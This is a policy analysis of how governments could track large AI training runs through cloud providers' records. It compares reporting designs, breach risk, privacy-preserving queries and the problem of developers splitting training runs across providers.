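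Developers could still split a run among several providers. Heim and colleagues think this would be impractical because each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so staying below a threshold set just above current models would take more than ten providers. That holds for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP against a threshold of 10²⁶, but two providers would be enough to hide a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶. They also recommend monitoring the rate of use, which is a better safeguard. A customer that trains for a month with one provider and then moves to another may never reach the threshold at either, but both would see it using compute fast enough to reach the threshold.

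### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules for cloud companies that went further than either paper in some ways, including by covering every foreign customer, however small. According to Rapa and Evans, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, a provider would have had to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and phone number, along with the IP address and time of every log-in. It would have had to keep the information used to verify a customer for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

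The provider would have kept most of this. Each year it would have certified to the department that its checks were up to date. It would also have had 15 days to report any foreign customer whose dealings with it could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) lists what such a report would have contained, including the expected compute, the start and finish dates and the customer's security practices.

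Providers had to report only transactions they knew about, but Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included being aware of a high probability that a reportable transaction existed. A provider therefore could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. Civil penalties could reach about $368,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Similar penalties encourage banks to report doubtful cases to protect themselves. Providers might have done the same, but so few foreign customers train large models that there would probably not have been too many reports to handle.

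i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet companies, told the department it had "grave concerns" about the privacy and security of personal and commercial information. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* pointed out that the "expansive" definition of cloud services covered domain name services and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their users. These are good arguments against checking every foreign customer, but they are much weaker against a rule limited to the few who train the largest models.

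Allison and Triolo raised problems that apply even to a narrow rule. Providers can see how much compute a customer uses, but would have to take the customer's word about safety tests and past security breaches. Foreign governments might also resent American companies reporting on their AI developers, and a group of French experts had already warned President Macron that the plan could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo preferred that developers report to their own governments and that cloud companies only confirm they had done so. This could work between allies, but it would do little about a Chinese developer renting chips through a front company.

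### Proposals for a government register

Biden's 2023 order also required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. This would have given the government a register of the largest clusters but not of their customers. Heim and colleagues suggested adding a register of advanced chips, updated each time one was reported sold or transferred, to help check that owners were declaring their clusters. The twice-yearly customer reports proposed in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would come closer to a central database of computing use.

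### The law in December 2026

The 2024 proposal appears to have stalled. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the AI reports, but the identity checks were based on an order Trump had signed in 2021. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025.

A bill from June 2026 suggests that no reporting duty has replaced it. The Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This permission would add little if the companies already had to report. It may be meant to create an exception to the Stored Communications Act's ban on voluntarily disclosing customer records.

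Customer checks have instead come through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the November 2026 license rule for chips in data centers that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Under the rule, data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. The license requirement exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

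The rule's threshold is based on the speed of the chips rather than the number of operations they perform, so a provider can apply it with little more than a billing record and the customer's true identity. The threshold is low, at roughly 760 H100s. At 34% utilization, that many chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, a fiftieth of the threshold in Biden's order. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies both within a data center and across linked ones, so a provider can't avoid it by spreading a customer's chips over several connected sites. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

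John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and co-sponsored the Cloud Security Act, called the rule "an important step" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule is open for public comment until January 19, so its details may change.

State laws place duties on AI developers instead of compute providers. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and also requires yearly independent audits from 2028. An incident report might lead officials to ask for compute records, but it can't replace them because the developer decides what to say about its own model.

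### How compute differs from banking

Compute is much more concentrated than banking. FinCEN receives reports from about 335,000 filers, while five companies own most of the world's AI compute. A regulator could inspect each large provider every year and search for a suspect by asking perhaps a few dozen firms, whereas FinCEN sends its requests to almost 14,000. But if one large provider neglected its records as TD Bank neglected its monitoring, a large part of the industry would go unmonitored.

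The customers who matter are also mostly companies, which have weaker privacy rights than people but more commercial secrets. If a developer moved 50,000 chips onto a single job, a rival who saw the usage log could estimate the new model's size and roughly when it would be ready. Measurements from inside the chips are even more sensitive because they could reveal details of the customer's data.

Unlike banks, which report on their customers, some of the largest compute providers would have to report on themselves. Google develops AI on its own chips, and Microsoft and Amazon have financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing power from them. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and developers with such ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit from faster AI development. They suggest rewards or protection for whistleblowers, direct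 inspections, and possibly limits on the closest partnerships.

A developer that buys its own chips has no provider, so a regulator would have to demand the logs from the developer itself. Egan and Heim thought the government would probably need new legal authority to cover in-house computing. Officials could use a register of chip sales to identify whom to ask, but not to find out how the chips had been used.

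## Breach exposure, oversight and cost compared for compute records

Take again a developer that rents 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips from one provider for 90 days. At 34% utilization, its training run passes 10²⁶ FLOP on day 86. What the government learns about this training run depends on which of three designs it has chosen:

| | Provider keeps records and answers requests | Provider also files triggered reports | Provider feeds a government database |
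|---|---|---|---|
| What the government sees | What it asks for | A report on this run | Chip use by every customer |
| When | After it asks, perhaps months later | Between the order and day 101, depending on the trigger | Within about a day |
| Who could object | The provider, and the developer if it knows | Nobody to one report, though either could challenge the rule | Nobody to one search, though either could challenge the rule |
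| What a thief could get | One provider's records | The same, or the agency's list of the largest runs | One provider's records, or everyone's |
| Who pays | Mostly the provider | The provider, plus a small agency team | The provider for the feed, taxpayers for the database |

In the second design, the timing of the report depends heavily on what triggers it. If the provider has to report within 15 days of the run passing 10²⁶ FLOP, the report could arrive as late as day 101, 11 days after the chips went idle or started working for someone else. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would come on days 43 and 69. A report triggered by the order could arrive before the run starts. Egan and Heim point out that customers usually negotiate orders this large with a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance.

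If providers keep the records themselves, the government has to learn about a run from another source before it can request the records, and the provider may have deleted the detailed logs by then.

### What a theft would cost

Suppose, as a made-up example, that ten providers each hold a tenth of the compute records, and each has an independent 2% chance of having all its records stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 18% a year, compared with 2% for a single central store with the same security. The average loss is 2% of the records a year in both cases.

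Splitting the records reduces the expected harm if they are worth more together than apart. A thief with one provider's logs might learn that a developer has put 40,000 chips on one job, while a thief with all ten providers' logs would learn everything the developer rents and how far ahead of its rivals it is. If harm grows as the 1.5 power of the share stolen, a theft of one-tenth does 0.1¹·⁵, or about 3.2%, of the harm of a theft of everything. The expected harm from ten such providers is then about 32% of that from the single store. With *n* equal providers and a power of *a*, the fraction is *n*¹⁻ᵃ. Nobody has measured *a* for compute records. Splitting them among ten providers doesn't help if *a* is 1, but cuts the expected harm to 10% if *a* is 2.

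The 32% figure is probably too favorable to the providers. Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine phone companies, so their risks were clearly not independent. If a quarter of each provider's risk came from attacks that hit all ten at once, the figure would rise to 49%. Cloud computing is also concentrated. If one provider held half the records and the other nine shared the rest, the figure would be 47% even with independent risks.

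But a government database would add a copy of records that providers mostly keep anyway. The next table sets the expected harm from the single store at 100 and returns to ten equal, independent providers:

| Design | Agency's yearly risk | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Providers only | No copy | 32 |
| Providers report 5% of records | 2% | 33 |
| The same, if reported records are ten times as sensitive | 2% | 43 |
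| Providers send everything | 0.5% | 57 |
| Providers send everything | 2% | 132 |
| Providers send everything | 4% | 232 |

Strong security at the agency reduces the extra breach exposure from a central database but can't eliminate it while the providers keep their own copies. If they deleted their records after sending them, the central database would be safer only if its yearly breach risk were below about 0.63%, about a third of the average provider's.

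There is little reason to expect either the government or private providers to keep records safe from breaches. The FBI lost surveillance data in 2026, and Heim and colleagues think that providers' usual defenses are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. Those hackers may be the ones who most want to know how fast American AI developers are growing. Heim and colleagues recommend stricter security standards for providers that can train frontier models, which would protect the models as well as the logs.

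### Who could stop an improper search

A provider can object to an excessive request, as Google did when police wanted data on all 19 phones near a robbery. But a provider that owns part of an AI developer might object because it wants to hide something, and a regulator would find it hard to tell whether that was the reason. The provider also understands the technology better than the regulator does, so Egan and Heim want the government to bring in outside experts to avoid depending on the companies it regulates.

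The developer is a better check. Unlike most bank customers, it has lawyers, money and a strong interest in keeping its plans secret. It can object only if it knows about the request, so the law should require notice unless a judge approves a delay. This protection is available under the first design, and under the second when officials ask for more than the report contains.

Private record-keeping also needs a regulator that enforces the rules from the start. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston that year. A compute regulator could test providers cheaply by renting chips under another name, running a job of known size and checking what the provider recorded.

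One advantage of a government database is that an inspector general can audit it and publish the results. Audits of FinCEN found serious problems, though some had lasted for years. Audits are less useful against new uses that the agency itself approves, as when TSA passed Secure Flight data to immigration officers. Trade negotiators or tax inspectors might well want a daily record of every company's computing. A law naming the permitted uses would help, but the first two designs also leave officials with much less data to reuse.

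### A few providers instead of 335,000 filers

Reporting should be far cheaper for compute than for banking. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can train frontier models. If ten providers each spent $21 million a year on compliance, as much as the bank with the highest costs in GAO's sample, the total would be $210 million, or about 0.5% of the $40.7 billion estimate for American financial institutions. The total would still be about twice what Seferis and Fist say a frontier training run costs, and providers would probably pass it on to their customers.

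The government would not need a large agency. FinCEN's 2024 budget included funding for 350 staff, or one for about every 960 filers. A compute office a tenth that size could assign three people to each of ten providers.

Sending all compute records to a central government database would cost more than leaving them with the providers, because the government would have to build and guard the database and the providers would have to agree on a format. The NSA's system for querying several phone companies cost about $100 million, partly because the companies stored their records in different ways. Ten compute providers would be easier to connect than hundreds, but measurements from different chips and networks are harder to standardize than phone records.

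All these estimates depend on a high threshold. The November 2026 export rule applies to customers with as few as about 760 H100s, so far more data centers have to check their customers. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly says that, for limits on training, having to monitor smaller clusters too would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

### Splitting a run across providers

The hardest case for private record-keeping is a customer who splits a training run so that no provider sees a reportable amount of compute. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting cash deposits to avoid bank reports. The easier way to do it is to train with one provider for a while and then move the partly trained model to the next, because this hardly changes the technical work.

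The customer can also use several providers at once. Each provider trains a copy of the model on different data, and the copies regularly exchange updates. Normally this happens after every training step and involves about as much data as the model itself, which requires special high-speed connections. But newer methods often cut the traffic by a factor of 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). Start-ups have used them to train models with about 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on chips on different continents. One model, INTELLECT-1, synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

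These models were far smaller than frontier models and performed worse than other models of their size. If a customer trained a trillion-parameter model this way, storing each parameter in two bytes, each copy would send 2 terabytes every 38 minutes. That averages about 7 gigabits a second, as much as 1,400 video streams at 5 megabits a second. The provider would see the traffic on its meter but could not tell from the volume alone whether the customer was training a model or running a modest video service.

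Seferis and Fist propose a way to catch both kinds of split:

1. Each provider flags jobs that could be part of a large training run, based on the number of operations, their speed and the bandwidth between machines. It might start at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order.
2. Providers share the flagged jobs with each other or send them to a central body, using customer codes instead of names.
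3. Someone adds up each customer's jobs, including simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data.
4. A regulator inspects the customer if the total passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years.

The speed test resembles the rate monitoring that Heim and colleagues recommend, but its limit is low enough to catch many other customers. About 3,100 H100s at 34% utilization would perform 10²⁶ operations in three years, and 1,000 would reach the first flag of 10²⁴ in 34 days. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training. But many more can presumably afford 3,100 chips, so inspectors might have to deal with many ordinary businesses.

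Researchers disagree about whether customers could avoid detection by disguising their training runs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) argues that the defense against splitting fails if customers can pass off training as something else. Seferis and Fist reason that a disguise can add fake activity but can't reduce the operations that training requires, so the provider would still flag the job. That is right for large jobs, but the disguise could still work at the next stage, when an inspector has to pick out the hidden training run from other large jobs.

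Seferis and Fist admit that their method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, since this would leave hardly any traffic to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that if distributed training keeps improving, regulators could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade. Kryś and colleagues still expect the companies with the most chips to lead, because the new training methods don't reduce the total computing a model needs.

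A developer could defeat the method more simply by using false identities. If it rents chips through three shell companies, adding up each customer's jobs produces three small totals. The scaled-back federal ownership database won't expose this, so providers would have to investigate large customers themselves. Network records might help when a job runs on two providers' machines at the same time, because the machines have to contact each other whatever names are on the accounts. Each provider's logs would then contain the other's internet addresses, unless the customer routed the traffic through somewhere else.

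### Querying the records where they are

If officials already suspect a customer, they can ask every large compute provider about it, as FinCEN asks banks under section 314(a). In both cases, each request reveals to the recipients whom the government suspects. With compute, one of the ten or so providers may be the suspect's business partner.

Officials could hide the name with a technique called private set intersection. Li, Ranbaduge and Ng (2024), in *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence*, describe a version in which the agency turns its list of suspects into a formula that equals zero only for their ID numbers. If the suspects are customers 3 and 7, the formula is:

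*f*(*x*) = (*x* − 3)(*x* − 7) = *x*² − 10*x* + 21

The agency encrypts the numbers in the formula and sends them to the providers, who can calculate with them but can't read them, so they don't learn who is on the list. For each customer *d*, each provider picks a random number *r* and returns the encrypted value of *r* × *f*(*d*) + *d*. For customer 7, *f*(7) is zero, so the agency decrypts the answer and gets 7. For customer 5, *f*(5) is −4, and if *r* is 1,000 the agency gets −3,995, which matches nobody. Real systems use much larger numbers, so the agency can't work backwards from the answer to the customer.

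To find a customer nobody suspects yet, the providers could compare their customer lists. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (Yang, You and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reveals an entry only if enough parties have it, along with which parties those are. The system splits a secret into shares. If two shares are enough to recover the secret, it is like the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each share is like a point on that line. Two points reveal the height, but any height is possible if only one point is known.

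In a test with ten parties holding 4,096 entries each, finding the entries that at least five parties shared took 3.5 seconds, or 60 seconds with a more secure version. All the parties ran on one server, so real providers would need longer. They would also need the more secure version, because the faster one resists collusion by at most two fewer parties than the number that must share an entry. It therefore gives no protection against collusion when the aim is to find customers who use just two providers.

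A match proves little by itself, because large AI developers often rent from several companies. The regulator needs the customer's total, which the providers can calculate without any of them learning how much either of the others supplied. Suppose three providers each supplied 40 units of compute, where a unit is 10²⁴ FLOP. The first splits its 40 into random parts, such as 13, −25 and 52, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. The other two do the same. Each provider then adds up the parts it holds and publishes the sum. The three sums add up to 120 units, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

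Financial authorities have tried private matching on a much larger scale. Li and colleagues report that for more than a decade, agencies in the European Union have used it to compare suspects. An Australian project tested an encrypted system for tracing money between institutions on a sample of real data covering more than 100 million accounts, though only in a simulated network. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that governments that don't trust each other run such calculations in a data center both sides have verified.

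These methods protect the data but don't check whether it is true. Yang and colleagues assume that everyone follows the procedure, so a provider could protect a favored developer by leaving it off the list. The NSA had a similar problem when it received wrong phone numbers in the right format. Another risk is that someone who repeats these searches often enough can recover a firm's entire data set, as Li and colleagues note. An agency that could test every registered company against a provider's records would soon have the provider's customer list, so the law would need to limit the number of queries and require an outsider to review the query log.

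### A small index, with the details left at the providers

A central index would be simpler. Each month, providers would send an agency one line for every customer above a set size, giving the customer's verified identity and owners, its chips, the dates and its total compute. The providers would keep the usage logs and network measurements. If a customer appeared in several providers' reports, the agency could add up the entries and ask those providers for the relevant logs. The providers or the customer could contest the request.

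If 1,000 customers each used two providers, the index would grow by 24,000 lines a year, few enough for an ordinary spreadsheet. The lines would still be sensitive because they would show who was building the largest models. The index belongs nearer to 43 than to 33 in the table of expected harm.

Replacing the names with codes would help only if the agency chose the codes carefully. Hashing, a common method, scrambles each name by a fixed rule that is hard to reverse. But there may be only a few hundred plausible AI developers, so a thief who knew the rule could scramble all their names and look for matches. Random codes would be safer, with the list matching codes to names stored on a separate system.

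Seferis and Fist would also let providers run such an exchange themselves. That would be a mistake for the largest ones, which compete with each other and often with their customers. Egan and Heim note that US antitrust authorities have approved of companies sharing information about cyber threats, but data on a rival's monthly chip use is much more valuable commercially. A public agency or an independent body would be a better custodian.

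Like other regular reports on customers, the index would probably need authorization from Congress, and a court might ask why it includes customers far below the threshold. A later administration could also abandon the index, as one did with the ownership database. The detailed records would still exist if a separate law required providers to keep them.

### Conditions that favor each design

Having providers keep records and answer requests is enough if the government mainly wants to investigate accidents, thefts or breaches of export controls after they happen. This works best if officials usually know whom to ask, providers are independent of their customers, and the law requires them to keep detailed logs for a year or more. It gives almost no warning of a run that officials haven't heard about.

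Triggered reports are better if the government needs to know before a model is finished and only a few very large runs matter. The trigger should be the size of the order or the rate of use, because a report based on total use can arrive too late. If customers could plausibly stay under the trigger by splitting their use across two or three providers, the index is worth its extra risk. Private calculations could replace the index once providers have shown they can run them reliably and a regulator can check the inputs.

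At present, the leading models take so much computing that the government can find them with far less information than a full feed would provide. The argument for a full feed would be stronger if dangerous models needed so little computing that developers could train them in small pieces across many providers, and if officials had only days to respond. The government would then need to match detailed records quickly. But it would also be collecting data on thousands of ordinary companies, which would increase both the harm from a theft and the temptation to reuse the data.

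None of these designs works as well for a developer that owns its chips, because the developer keeps the records about itself. Under any of them, government inspectors would need access to the developer's data center to check how many chips it has and how much power they use.
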